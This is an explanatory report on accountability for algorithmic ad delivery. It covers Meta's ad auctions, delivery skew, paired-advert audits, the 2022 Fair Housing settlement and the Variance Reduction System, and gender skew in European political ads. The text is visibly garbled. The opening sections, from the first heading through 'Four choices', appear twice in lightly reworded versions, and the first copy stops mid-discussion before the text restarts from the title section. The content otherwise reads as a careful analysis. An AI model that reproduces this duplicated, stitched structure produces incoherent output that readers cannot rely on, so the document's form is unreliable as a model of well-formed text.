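# Accountability for AI that decides who sees content, not what it says

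## How software decides who sees what

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user of a website or app. Social networks, video services and online shops all use such systems, and related software chooses the adverts that appear alongside the content. Suppose an electrical firm pays Instagram to show an advert for apprenticeships and makes every adult in Manchester eligible to see it. In the first week, most of the people who see it are men in their twenties. In the second week, the audience is older and includes more women, though the firm hasn't changed the advert or its settings. It isn't obvious who, if anyone, should answer for who saw the advert and who didn't: the firm, Instagram's owner Meta, or the rival advertisers who wanted the same space.

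Distribution means deciding who sees a piece of content, in what order and how often. It is separate from generating content, which means producing text, images, audio or video with an AI system. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) explain why distribution matters even when the content is unremarkable. A platform has far more to show than anyone can look at, so whoever orders the options influences which ones people notice and which businesses grow. Ranking is also difficult for the law to address, they write, because it is a continuous series of design choices with no single act to object to, and because users often can't tell whether relevance or payment made an item prominent.

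### From millions of items to one screen

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on what feeds do to their users, borrows a four-stage description of a social media feed from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest a particular user. Ranking scores each of the 500. Finally, re-ranking compares the top-scoring items with one another and might, for instance, break up a run of posts by the same person.

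Brown gives a simplified version of the ranking score, in which P stands for a predicted probability:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The platform's staff pick the weights. With the weights above, a 2% chance that the user shares a post counts for as much as a 20% chance that the user likes it. Doubling the weight on shares would push widely shared posts up everyone's feed at once, without anybody at the company looking at the posts. Models estimate the probabilities, based more on the user's past behaviour than on age, location or social connections. This is a form of profiling, which means using personal data to predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour.

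Adverts pass through a similar funnel, except that advertisers also bid to have them shown. On Meta's platforms the advertiser first chooses an audience, and only adverts whose chosen audience includes the viewer can compete. A system called Andromeda then handles candidate generation, narrowing tens of millions of adverts to a few thousand, according to Meta (2024). Larger models predict how the viewer would respond to those, and an auction determines which advert is shown. Instagram calculates a "total value score" for each advert from the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants (such as visit a website or install an app) and a measure of the advert's quality. The advert with the highest score wins, even if another advertiser bid more.

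Meta uses a very large model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), to improve the smaller models that make these predictions. It trains GEM on adverts and on people's reactions to adverts and ordinary posts, with histories that can run to thousands of events per person. It then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of models that serve users directly. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in its lookup tables and billions more in the rest of the network. Meta trains it on several thousand specialised chips, and the computation used for training has quadrupled in twelve months.

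These models also have to be quick. Meta (2026) reports that the Adaptive Ranking Model, which has ranked adverts on Instagram since late 2025, can hold about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. No employee can review a decision at that speed, so people can only check the design beforehand or the records afterwards.

The records may be getting harder to interpret. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief Susan Li announced a Generative Recommender. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to consider adverts and a person's preferences together and predict the best match. The older method scored every possible advert separately. An inspector can ask why one advert scored above another, but it is less clear what to ask about a model that predicts the best match directly. So far, though, Meta has described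 using the new model only in retrieval, the stage that gathers candidates.

Meta has good commercial reasons to keep going. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion came from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). On the July call, Li credited GEM and related models with 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions, meaning purchases and other results that advertisers pay for. These are the company's own figures for advertisers' success, and they don't show which people stopped seeing which adverts.

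### One auction, two viewers

A small auction with invented numbers shows how an advert can fail to reach people whom nobody excluded. Ad A is the apprenticeship advert and Ad B is for a phone contract. Both advertisers have made everyone eligible to see their adverts. Each bids an amount per response, and an advert's score is its bid multiplied by its predicted response rate.

| | Bid | Predicted response, people like Ann | Score for Ann | Predicted response, people like Ben | Score for Ben |
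|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A (apprenticeship) | $2 | 1% | 0.02 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Ad B (phone contract) | $3 | 1% | 0.03 | 1% | 0.03 |

Ann sees the phone contract and Ben sees the apprenticeship. The multiplication simplifies Meta's method, which also includes quality in the score. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a page for software developers, explains that the company calculates an "effective bid" from the advertiser's bid, the bidding strategy and the probability of the result the advertiser wants.

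Suppose there are a thousand people like Ann and a thousand like Ben. Ad A's eligible audience, everyone the advertiser's targeting allows to see it, is evenly split, but the people who actually see it are all like Ben. In real auctions, the rivals change from moment to moment and predictions differ from person to person, so the audience would be mostly, but not entirely, people like Ben. This is a delivery skew, a difference in make-up between the people who saw an advert and those who were eligible, or between the audiences of two comparable adverts. Outside audits have found it in real adverts on Meta's platforms.

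The skew can occur even when the software works as its designers intended. The predictions of 1% and 3% may be accurate, and Ann still doesn't hear about the job. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is being advertised. Few people would mind if she missed an advert for fishing tackle, but missing one for a job is more serious. The formula handles both adverts in the same way.

The outcome also depends on Ad B. If the phone company cuts its bid to $1.50, Ad B's score falls to 0.015 for both viewers and the apprenticeship advert wins Ann as well. The audience could change in this way between the first week and the second without the electrical firm doing anything. To win Ann against the original $3 bid, the firm would have to know that it was missing her and raise its own bid from $2 to more than $3.

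The 1% could also be a poor early guess that persists. Instagram says its predictions improve as more people view an advert and react to it. If people like Ann hardly ever see the apprenticeship advert, the system collects little new evidence about them with which to correct the guess. A platform can avoid this by deliberately showing the advert to some of these people anyway, at a small cost in revenue.

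### Four choices

Showing someone an advert can involve several decisions that are easy to confuse. Someone decides what the advert says. The advertiser decides who may see it, which is called ad targeting. The platform decides which of those eligible people actually see it, which is called ad delivery. Someone may also alter the wording to suit the recipient, which is called message tailoring. In Ann and Ben's auction, the firm wrote the text and set the targeting, Meta's software handled the delivery, and nobody tailored the message.

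A rule's effect depends on which of these it covers. Instagram limits the categories advertisers may use to build an audience for adverts about credit, employment or housing. This stops an employer from deliberately excluding some groups, but it doesn't help Ann, because the electrical firm hadn't excluded anyone.

Advertisers also have a shrinking role in deciding who sees their adverts. Meta's automated advertising tools, Advantage+, treat most of what an advertiser enters about its audience as a suggestion, according to the trade publication PPC Land, with location and minimum age as the hard limits in practice. In mid-2026, Meta put the annual rate of revenue from its full Advantage+ campaigns at over $75 billion. PPC Land also reports that advertisers have long complained that a system optimised for clicks tends to find older people who click more, whatever audience the advertiser requested.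 As advertisers leave more to the platform, their targeting settings can explain less about who saw an advert.

Some systems both generate content and decide which other content people see. A search engine does this when it answers a question with an AI-written summary of the results. If the summary misreports a website, the fault is in what it says. But the software also chose which websites to draw on and which to leave out, and most of those websites wanted the reader's attention. An accurate summary can still send all its readers to one shop. Comparing the summary with its sources is enough to check a complaint about accuracy, but checking a complaint about selection requires knowing which other pages were available and why the software left them out.

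A system that writes a different advert for each person is harder to check for skew. Parts of such a system already exist. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, and Advantage+ decides which version each person sees. On the July call Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, looked forward to a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" in its feeds. If every version has an audience of one, it makes little sense to ask whether that audience was skewed. Ann and Ben might both see an advert from the electrical firm, but his might describe the apprenticeship and hers an office job at lower pay.

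I would still keep the distinction here, but the thing to compare has to change.

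## How software decides who sees what

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each user of a website or app. Social networks, video services and online shops all use such systems, and related software chooses the adverts that appear alongside the content. Suppose an electrical firm pays Instagram to show an advert for apprenticeships and makes every adult in Manchester eligible to see it. In the first week, most of the people who see it are men in their twenties. In the second week, the audience is older and includes more women, though the firm hasn't changed the advert or its settings. Some people heard about the apprenticeships and others didn't, and it isn't obvious who should answer for that. It could be the firm, Instagram's owner Meta, the rival advertisers who wanted the same space, or nobody.

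Distribution means deciding which people see a piece of content, in what order and how often. It is different from producing generated content, which is text, images, audio or video made by an AI system. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) explains why distribution matters even when the content is unremarkable. A platform has far more to show than anyone can look at, so whoever orders the options influences which ones people notice and which businesses grow. Franck and Peitz also find ranking difficult for the law to address, because it is a continuous series of design choices with no single act to object to, and users often can't tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant or because somebody paid.

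### From millions of items to one screen

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical article on what feeds do to their users, describes a social media feed in four stages, a description it takes from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation first removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest a particular user. Ranking gives each of the 500 a score. Re-ranking compares the highest-scoring items with one another and might, for instance, break up a run of posts by the same person.

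Brown gives a simplified version of the ranking score, in which P stands for a predicted probability:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

The platform's staff pick the weights. With the weights above, a 2% chance that the user shares a post counts for as much as a 20% chance that the user likes it. Doubling the weight on shares would push widely shared posts up everyone's feed without anybody at the company looking at a single post. The probabilities come from models and depend more on the user's past behaviour than on age, location or social connections. This is a form of profiling, which means using personal data to predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour.

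Adverts pass through a similar funnel, except that advertisers also bid to have them shown. On Meta's platforms, the advertiser first chooses an audience, and the advert can compete only for viewers in that audience. According to Meta (2024), a system called Andromeda then handles candidate generation, narrowing tens of millions of adverts to a few thousand. Larger models predict how the viewer would respond to those, and an auction decides which advert is shown. Instagram calculates a "total value score" for each advert from the advertiser's bid, the estimated chance that this viewer will do what the advertiser wants (such as visit a website or install an app) and a measure of the advert's quality. The advert with the highest score wins, even if another advertiser bid more.

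Meta improves the models that make these predictions using a very large model called the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, or GEM. It trains GEM on adverts and on people's reactions to both adverts and ordinary posts, with histories that can run to thousands of events per person. It then transfers what GEM has learned to hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in its lookup tables and billions more in the rest of the network. Meta trains it on several thousand specialised chips, and the computation used for training has quadrupled in twelve months.

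These models also have to be quick. Meta (2026) reports that its Adaptive Ranking Model, which has ranked adverts on Instagram since late 2025, can hold about a trillion parameters and responds in roughly a tenth of a second. No employee can review a decision at that speed, so people can only check the design beforehand or the records afterwards.

The records may be getting harder to interpret. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li announced a Generative Recommender. It uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to consider adverts and a person's preferences together and predict the best match. The older method scored every possible advert separately. An inspector can ask why one advert scored higher than another, but it is less clear what to ask about a model that predicts the best match directly. So far, though, Meta has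 described using the new model only in retrieval, the stage that gathers candidates.

Meta has good commercial reasons to keep going. About 3.6 billion people use at least one of its apps each day. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, of which $63.06 billion came from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). On the July call, Li credited GEM and related models with 8.3% more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7% more conversions, meaning purchases and other results that advertisers want. These are the company's own figures. They measure success for advertisers and don't show which people stopped seeing which adverts.

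### One auction, two viewers

An auction with invented numbers shows how an advert can fail to reach people whom nobody excluded. Ad A is the apprenticeship advert and Ad B is for a phone contract. Both advertisers have made everyone eligible. Each advertiser bids an amount per response, and each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its predicted response rate.

| | Bid | Predicted response, people like Ann | Score for Ann | Predicted response, people like Ben | Score for Ben |
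|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A (apprenticeship) | $2 | 1% | 0.02 | 3% | 0.06 |
| Ad B (phone contract) | $3 | 1% | 0.03 | 1% | 0.03 |

Ann sees the phone contract and Ben sees the apprenticeship. The multiplication is a simplification, since the real score also includes quality, but Meta uses the same principle. Its *Bidding overview*, a page for software developers, says the company calculates an "effective bid" from the advertiser's bid, the bidding strategy and the probability of the result the advertiser wants.

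Suppose there are a thousand people like Ann and a thousand like Ben. Ad A's eligible audience, meaning everyone the advertiser's targeting allows to see it, is split evenly between the two groups, but the people who actually see it are all like Ben. In real auctions, rival ads change from moment to moment and predictions differ from person to person, so the audience would usually include some people like Ann, but more like Ben. This imbalance is a delivery skew, which is a difference in make-up between the people who saw an advert and those who were eligible, or between the audiences of two comparable adverts. Outside audits have found such skews in real adverts on Meta's platforms.

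The skew can arise even if the predictions of 1% and 3% are accurate. In that case the software has done what its designers intended, and Ann has still not heard about the job. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the advert offers. Few people would mind if she missed an advert for fishing tackle, but a job is more important, and the formula doesn't account for the difference.

The outcome also depends on Ad B. If the phone company cuts its bid to $1.50, Ad B's score falls to 0.015 for both viewers and the apprenticeship advert wins Ann as well. This is one way the audience could change between the first week and the second without the electrical firm doing anything. To win Ann against the original $3 bid, the firm would have to bid more than $3, up from its current $2, and it would also have to know that it was missing her.

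Another worry about the 1% is that a poor early guess could persist. Instagram explains that its predictions improve as more people view an advert and react to it. If people like Ann hardly ever see the apprenticeship advert, the system collects little new evidence about them. A platform could get round this by showing the advert to some of them anyway, probably at a small cost in revenue.

### Four choices

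The example involves four decisions that are easy to confuse. Somebody decides what the advert says. The advertiser decides who may see it, which is ad targeting. The platform decides which of those people actually see it, which is ad delivery. Somebody may also alter the message to suit the recipient, which is message tailoring. In Ann and Ben's auction, the firm wrote the text and set the targeting, Meta's software handled the delivery, and nobody tailored the message.

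A rule's effect depends on which of these it addresses. Instagram limits the categories that advertisers may use to target adverts about credit, employment or housing. This makes it harder for an employer to exclude a group deliberately, but it doesn't help Ann, because the electrical firm had excluded no one.

Advertisers also have less and less say in who sees their adverts. PPC Land, a trade publication, explains that Advantage+, Meta's set of automated advertising tools, treats what an advertiser enters about its audience as a suggestion, and that in practice only location and minimum age are hard limits. In mid-2026, Meta said its end-to-end Advantage+ tools were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of over $75 billion. PPC Land also reports a complaint that a system optimised for clicks tends to find older people who click more, whatever audience the advertiser wanted. As advertisers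 leave more to the platform, their targeting settings explain less about who saw an advert.

Some systems both generate content and decide who sees what. A search engine that answers a question with an AI-written summary of the results is one example. If the summary misreports a website, the fault is in what it says. But the software also chooses which websites to draw on, from among many whose owners are competing for the reader's attention. Even an entirely accurate summary can send all its readers to one shop. Checking for errors requires comparing the summary with its sources, while checking for favouritism requires knowing which other pages were available and why the software left them out.

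A system that writes a different advert for each person is a harder case. Parts of such a system already exist. By Meta's count, more than 9 million small businesses use at least one of its AI tools for making adverts, and Advantage+ chooses which version of an advert each person sees. If only one person sees each version, it makes little sense to ask whether that version's audience was skewed. Ann and Ben might both see an advert from the electrical firm, with Ben's describing the apprenticeship and Ann's describing an office job at lower pay. An auditor who counted only how many people the firm had reached would find nothing wrong. It is more useful to compare what the firm offered Ann with what it offered Ben. Tailoring and delivery have merged in practice here, but an auditor can still check whether each advert is true separately from examining the pattern across them. Some chatbots now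 raise both questions too, since they write answers and show adverts beside them.

### What it takes to hold someone accountable

Accountability for a decision about who sees what has three parts. A named party must explain the decision. Other people must be able to check the explanation, because one that nobody can check is closer to public relations. Consequences must follow if the decision or the explanation is bad.

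Instagram's "Why you're seeing this ad" feature is a fair test of the definition. From the menu on any advert, a viewer can open details of whom the advertiser wants to reach, then go to the advert's entry in Meta's ad repository, a public, searchable archive. This gives the viewer a partial explanation from a named company. But the explanation covers the advertiser's wishes more than the platform's prediction, and one viewer can't check it against what happened to everybody else. Ann can't use the feature to ask about the apprenticeship because she never saw the advert that the menu is attached to.

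Governments, courts and platforms rely on a fairly small set of tools to do better than this:

- Disclosure requires a company to reveal something, such as who paid for an advert or that an AI system made a picture.
- User choice gives people controls over what they see, like Instagram's "Your Algo" page, where users describe in ordinary language what they want from their recommendations.
- Risk assessment makes a company look for the harms its own system could cause and record what it will do about them.
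- An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, by an auditor whom the company hires or by outsiders.
- Researcher access to data lets independent researchers study records that otherwise stay inside the platform.
- Liability makes a company answer in court for harm, usually by paying for it.
- Prohibition forbids a practice outright, for example targeting adverts with certain kinds of personal data.

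Few of these measures cover all three parts of accountability alone. Disclosure and risk assessments produce explanations, which may be wrong. Audits and data access let outsiders check those explanations, but an auditor's finding has no force unless a regulator, a court or an embarrassed company acts on it. Liability and prohibition supply the consequences, but both require evidence. User choice differs from the rest because it gives users part of the decision and requires nobody to explain anything. It can help a person who is tired of seeing something, but it isn't much help to Ann, who would have to request an advert she doesn't know exists.

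Disclosure most often takes the form of a label on the item itself, which doesn't show how the item was distributed. Suppose the apprenticeship advert reaches 450 of the thousand people like Ben and 50 of the thousand like Ann. All 500 viewers could read the same accurate label identifying the advert as paid for and its picture as drawn by an AI system. Nothing on their screens would show that nine times as many people like Ben saw the advert, and the 950 people like Ann who missed it would see no label at all. Finding the difference requires knowing how many people in each group were eligible and how many of them saw the advert. An ad repository that breaks down the people reached by age and sex supplies the second figure for those groups. The first depends on the platform's own records, and even the platform may not hold the traits, such as ethnicity, that an investigator would want to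 compare.

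## Meta's ad delivery: outside audits and a legal settlement

Researchers outside Meta can test its ad delivery by buying two adverts with the same targeting, budget and timing, then comparing their audiences. They can't look up how many people in each group were eligible to see an advert, but the eligible audience is the same for both, so the targeting can't explain any difference in who sees them. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues developed this paired method for *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They ran job and housing adverts on Facebook with neutral targeting and found that the audiences were skewed by gender and race.

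The subject of an advert can strongly affect who sees it. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) reports that, in the same research, bodybuilding adverts went to an audience that was more than 80% male. That skew probably harms nobody. A skew in job adverts is more serious, but it may have an innocent explanation. For example, an advert for lorry drivers might reach mostly men because more men hold the licence.

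Imana, Korolova and Heidemann controlled for differences in qualification in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing jobs with similar requirements. Suppose two firms want delivery drivers, and both require a driving licence and a car. The first firm's current drivers are mostly men, and the second's are mostly women. If the first firm's advert reaches more men than the second's, differences in qualification can't be the reason, because the same people qualify for both jobs. The platform's software is a much more likely cause. The same researchers later used this method to audit adverts for colleges and found skew there too, in this case by race.

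### How big a gap is too big for chance?

Suppose an auditor runs adverts for the two delivery firms. Women make up 45% of the 4,000 people who see the first advert and 52% of the 4,000 who see the second, which is 1,800 women against 2,080. Even if the software treated the adverts identically, the two percentages would differ a little by luck. Across both audiences, 48.5% of viewers are women, and from this the auditor can calculate the typical size of a chance difference, known as the standard error:

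√(0.485 × 0.515 × (1/4,000 + 1/4,000)) ≈ 0.0112, or 1.1 percentage points

The 7-point gap is about 6.3 times its standard error, the typical size of a gap produced by chance. This ratio is called z, and chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a billion tries. With only 100 viewers per advert, the same gap would have a z of about 1, and chance would produce a gap at least that big about a third of the time.

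The calculation treats every viewer as an independent draw, which isn't quite right because early clicks can influence who sees the advert later. Careful auditors therefore repeat the test on fresh audiences.

Even a repeatable gap doesn't show what caused it. Corpus and Koenecke describe three common causes: the platform's predictions of relevance, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups respond. Lambrecht and Tucker found that competition from other advertisers skewed the delivery of adverts for careers in science and technology, which reached more men because women were more expensive to reach. The auditor also can't tell which of the two delivery firms' adverts had the skewed audience. If 52% of the eligible people were women, the second advert's audience was exactly representative and the first was 7 points off. The z value doesn't show whether either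 advert broke the law.

### The 2022 settlement

The US government began its case against Facebook in August 2018 with a complaint under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing. The complaint covered both Facebook's targeting options and its delivery of adverts. In 2019 the company settled a separate lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and removed many of the targeting options for housing adverts. It also replaced its tool for finding people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Sapiezynski and colleagues later audited the modified version, called Special Ad Audience, and found that demographic bias persisted.

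The Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and settled with it the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, called this the department's first case challenging algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty available. That sum is trivial for Meta, so the settlement mattered for what it required the company to build.

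This was the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which compares the people who see a housing advert with those who could have seen it. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who saw more adverts in that time count for more. For the actual audience, the VRS counts impressions, meaning the number of times the advert appeared on a screen. The variance for sex is then:

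Variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − delivered share of men| + |eligible share of women − delivered share of women|)

The apprenticeship advert reached 450 people like Ben and 50 like Ann, out of a thousand of each. If everyone like Ben is a man, everyone like Ann is a woman, they all see the same number of adverts, and each person reached saw this one once, then the eligible shares are 50% men and 50% women, and the delivered shares are 90% men and 10% women. The variance is 40%, which is the proportion of impressions that would have to move from men to women for the shares to match.

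Weighting by past impressions can change the result. If the men had seen twice as many adverts as the women over the month, the eligible shares would be 67% and 33%. An apprenticeship advert would then have a variance of zero if two-thirds of its impressions went to men. I think this is a weakness, because it builds an existing difference in who sees adverts into the standard for judging new ones.

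Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race and ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and zip code to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. Meta then assigns the person to a group using a 50% threshold. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) warn in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that such estimates can be highly inaccurate and that ignoring the errors may make disparities look smaller. If the method misclassifies some Black users as White and some White users as Black, the measured difference between the two groups will tend to be smaller than the actual difference.

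Once a housing advert is running, the VRS measures its variance at intervals and adjusts the advertiser's bids. For the apprenticeship advert, it could raise the bid for people like Ann or lower it for people like Ben. The model that chooses the adjustment receives the latest variance measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not any individual's race or sex.

The two sides agreed targets in January 2023. They set the percentage of housing adverts that Meta had to keep within each limit:

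| Maximum variance | Adverts with at least 300 impressions | Adverts with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, had to verify compliance every four months. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues explain that Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It runs no test adverts and receives no information about costs. This arrangement should catch arithmetic mistakes but is much less likely to catch mistakes in the totals. If Meta missed its targets in two consecutive periods, the dispute could eventually go to court.

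Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, as the Justice Department announced when the parties agreed the targets. Meta's duty to follow the settlement and the court's power to enforce it last only for that term, so unless the parties agreed an extension, Meta is no longer obliged to run the VRS. It is unclear whether the company still holds housing adverts to the same targets. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest revised in December 2024. The government promised not to bring related lawsuits under the Act only during the term, but it permanently gave up its claims about Meta's conduct before the settlement.

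### Does the system work?

Imana and colleagues tested the VRS by running each advert twice, once with the system on and once with it off. They couldn't use real housing adverts, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those and may reject undeclared ones. Instead, they took other adverts and falsely declared one copy of each as housing, which switched the VRS on. The six adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. They expected the hair product advert to reach mainly Black women and the golf advert to reach mainly White men.

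The audiences came from North Carolina's public voter records, which give each voter's race and gender. Each audience list contained 30,000 people, split equally among Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an advert, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore drew Black voters from one set of regions and White voters from another, and inferred each viewer's race from their region. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. With six adverts, separate tests for race and gender, and three audiences, there were 36 pairs, for a total budget of $1,440.

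The VRS reduced racial variance from above 10% in all 18 race tests to below 10% in every one, and below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was lower to begin with. It was below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests even with the system off.

These figures are somewhat circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the adverts that had the VRS on, which almost guarantees that those adverts look close to the target. A separate check supports the estimate, though. Meta had matched more of the White voters than the Black voters on the lists to real accounts, and the researchers estimated that the matched audience was 43% Black, close to the 42% they had used.

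Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit, so the researchers also declared the hair advert in each of those categories. Black users received 43–44% of impressions when the advert was declared as housing, 55–60% when it was declared as employment or credit, and 60–65% with the VRS off. The test covered only one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version, which would apply to an apprenticeship advert, is considerably weaker than the housing version.

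On average, the VRS also cut the number of people an advert reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. This is likely because the system bids more for people who are expensive to reach, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people. Advertisers can't see this because Meta doesn't report the adjustments or the bids.

In four of the six tests with the hair advert, both groups being compared saw less of it with the VRS on. Philosophers and lawyers call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. For example, if Meta cut the number of people like Ben who saw the apprenticeship advert from 450 to 50, the variance would fall from 40% to zero, but no additional people like Ann would hear about the job.

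### What the targets leave out

Some of these problems come from the settlement's terms. The targets count impressions, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would fully satisfy them. They also give an advert with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million, so Meta could meet them on small campaigns without changing how it delivers the largest ones.

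Imana and colleagues estimated what share of impressions Meta could exempt by leaving out its largest adverts. Under the 10% limit for race, Meta may leave out 19% of adverts with at least a thousand impressions. The researchers sampled about 33,000 political adverts, for which Meta publishes spending and impressions, and assumed that housing adverts vary similarly in size. On that assumption, leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all impressions. The researchers present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta has used it. Guidehouse could check by comparing the sizes of the adverts that met the limit with those that didn't.

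The targets also cover only sex and estimated race, although the government's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for lawyers based on the same evaluation, adds that the VRS doesn't deal with combinations of traits. An advert could reach the right number of women and of Black users but still miss Black women.

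Adding more traits would be hard because Meta would need to measure or guess each one. Counting people reached instead of impressions looks much easier, because Meta already reports both figures to its advertisers.

### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They divided a $20 budget equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared the result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person. This is good evidence that the VRS costs more because of how Meta built it, not because fairer delivery has to cost more.

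An employer or landlord couldn't copy the method, because Meta doesn't let them target job or housing adverts by sex or race. The rule is meant to stop deliberate exclusion, but it also stops advertisers from correcting a skew they didn't cause. Meta could split the budget on the advertiser's behalf, using the estimates of race it already uses for the VRS.

Another difficulty with budget splitting is that platforms don't have a demographic label for everybody. The VRS leaves impressions on users of unknown gender out of its calculation for sex. Corpus and Koenecke studied the problem on Google Search, where it is probably bigger because many people search without logging in. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and doesn't let advertisers target the unknown group by itself. People without a label may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so a campaign aimed only at labelled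 men and women could miss people a public service particularly wants to reach.

Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that wanted its ads for small-business help to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, men received 55.0% of the impressions labelled by gender in a campaign that Google's software optimised for clicks. Corpus and Koenecke then ran two kinds of replacement campaign for six weeks. One targeted men and women separately. The other also included users of unknown gender, pairing them alternately with the men and with the women.

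| | Men's share of spending | Men's share of impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Men and women separately, with unknown users | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Men and women separately, without unknown users | 49.9% | 52.2% |

Corpus and Koenecke describe the version with unknown users as a useful middle ground, and it was cheaper than targeting men and women alone, but I find the evidence for this campaign thin. That version made spending more equal, but it reduced men's share of impressions by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Spending equally on men and women also didn't reach them equally, because women cost more to reach when the agency targeted them separately. In a second campaign, which Google had optimised for further clicks on the agency's website, targeting men and women alone turned a slight skew towards women into one towards men.

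Imana and colleagues also found that budget splitting cost less than the VRS, but on Google it cost substantially more than an ordinary campaign that ignored gender. Either the advertiser or the platform still has to pay for a more balanced audience.

### Political adverts

Paired tests give researchers control, but only over the few adverts they buy themselves. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) instead analysed adverts that parties had already run. Their sample contained more than 110,000 adverts on Facebook and Instagram from the three months before the 2024 European Parliament elections, in 25 countries. They didn't need to buy adverts because Meta's ad repository lists the age and gender of the people who saw each political advert.

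The analysis compared populist parties' adverts with other parties' adverts, using only those that hadn't targeted either gender. It adjusted for the country, the advert's timing, the ages it targeted, the number of competing political adverts, the tone of its text and the content of its images. After these adjustments, men's share of the audience minus women's was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties. Compared with adverts from centrist parties, those from far-right parties leaned towards men by 7.0 points on the same measure, and those from far-left parties leaned towards women by 7.4.

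The paper's abstract describes the effect as a 6-point higher male share, but the main analysis measures men's share minus women's share. A 6-point change in that difference raises the male share by only about 3 points, for example from 53% to 56%. One check in the appendix does give 6.2 points for the male share itself, but this is hard to reconcile with the far-right figure, which falls from 7.0 to 3.5 in the same check, as expected when measuring one share instead of the difference.

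Bär and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause. Meta's software may have learned that men respond more to populist adverts and shown them to more men. But the researchers couldn't see whether a party had targeted people by interest, occupation or location. If a populist party had aimed its adverts at football fans, for example, its audience would lean male even if Meta's delivery had no effect. A paired test would rule this out, since the auditor sets the targeting for both adverts. The election study is larger and more realistic, and both methods show that neutral gender targeting often doesn't produce a balanced audience.

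### Meta's position and the limits of outside audits

Meta doesn't dispute that delivery can differ between groups, but it has always denied the government's allegation of unlawful discrimination. When it launched the VRS, Meta (2023) said that it already banned discriminatory advertising and had removed targeting by gender, age and zip code for certain adverts. It acknowledged that people's interests and activity could still affect which groups saw an advert, and presented the VRS as a way to bring the actual audience closer to the eligible one.

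There is also a reasonable argument for allowing some skew. Showing people adverts they are likely to respond to saves them time and advertisers money. If groups respond at different rates, equal delivery will produce fewer responses for the same budget. The argument is weaker for jobs and housing, where past low response rates may reflect the same exclusion the law is meant to end.

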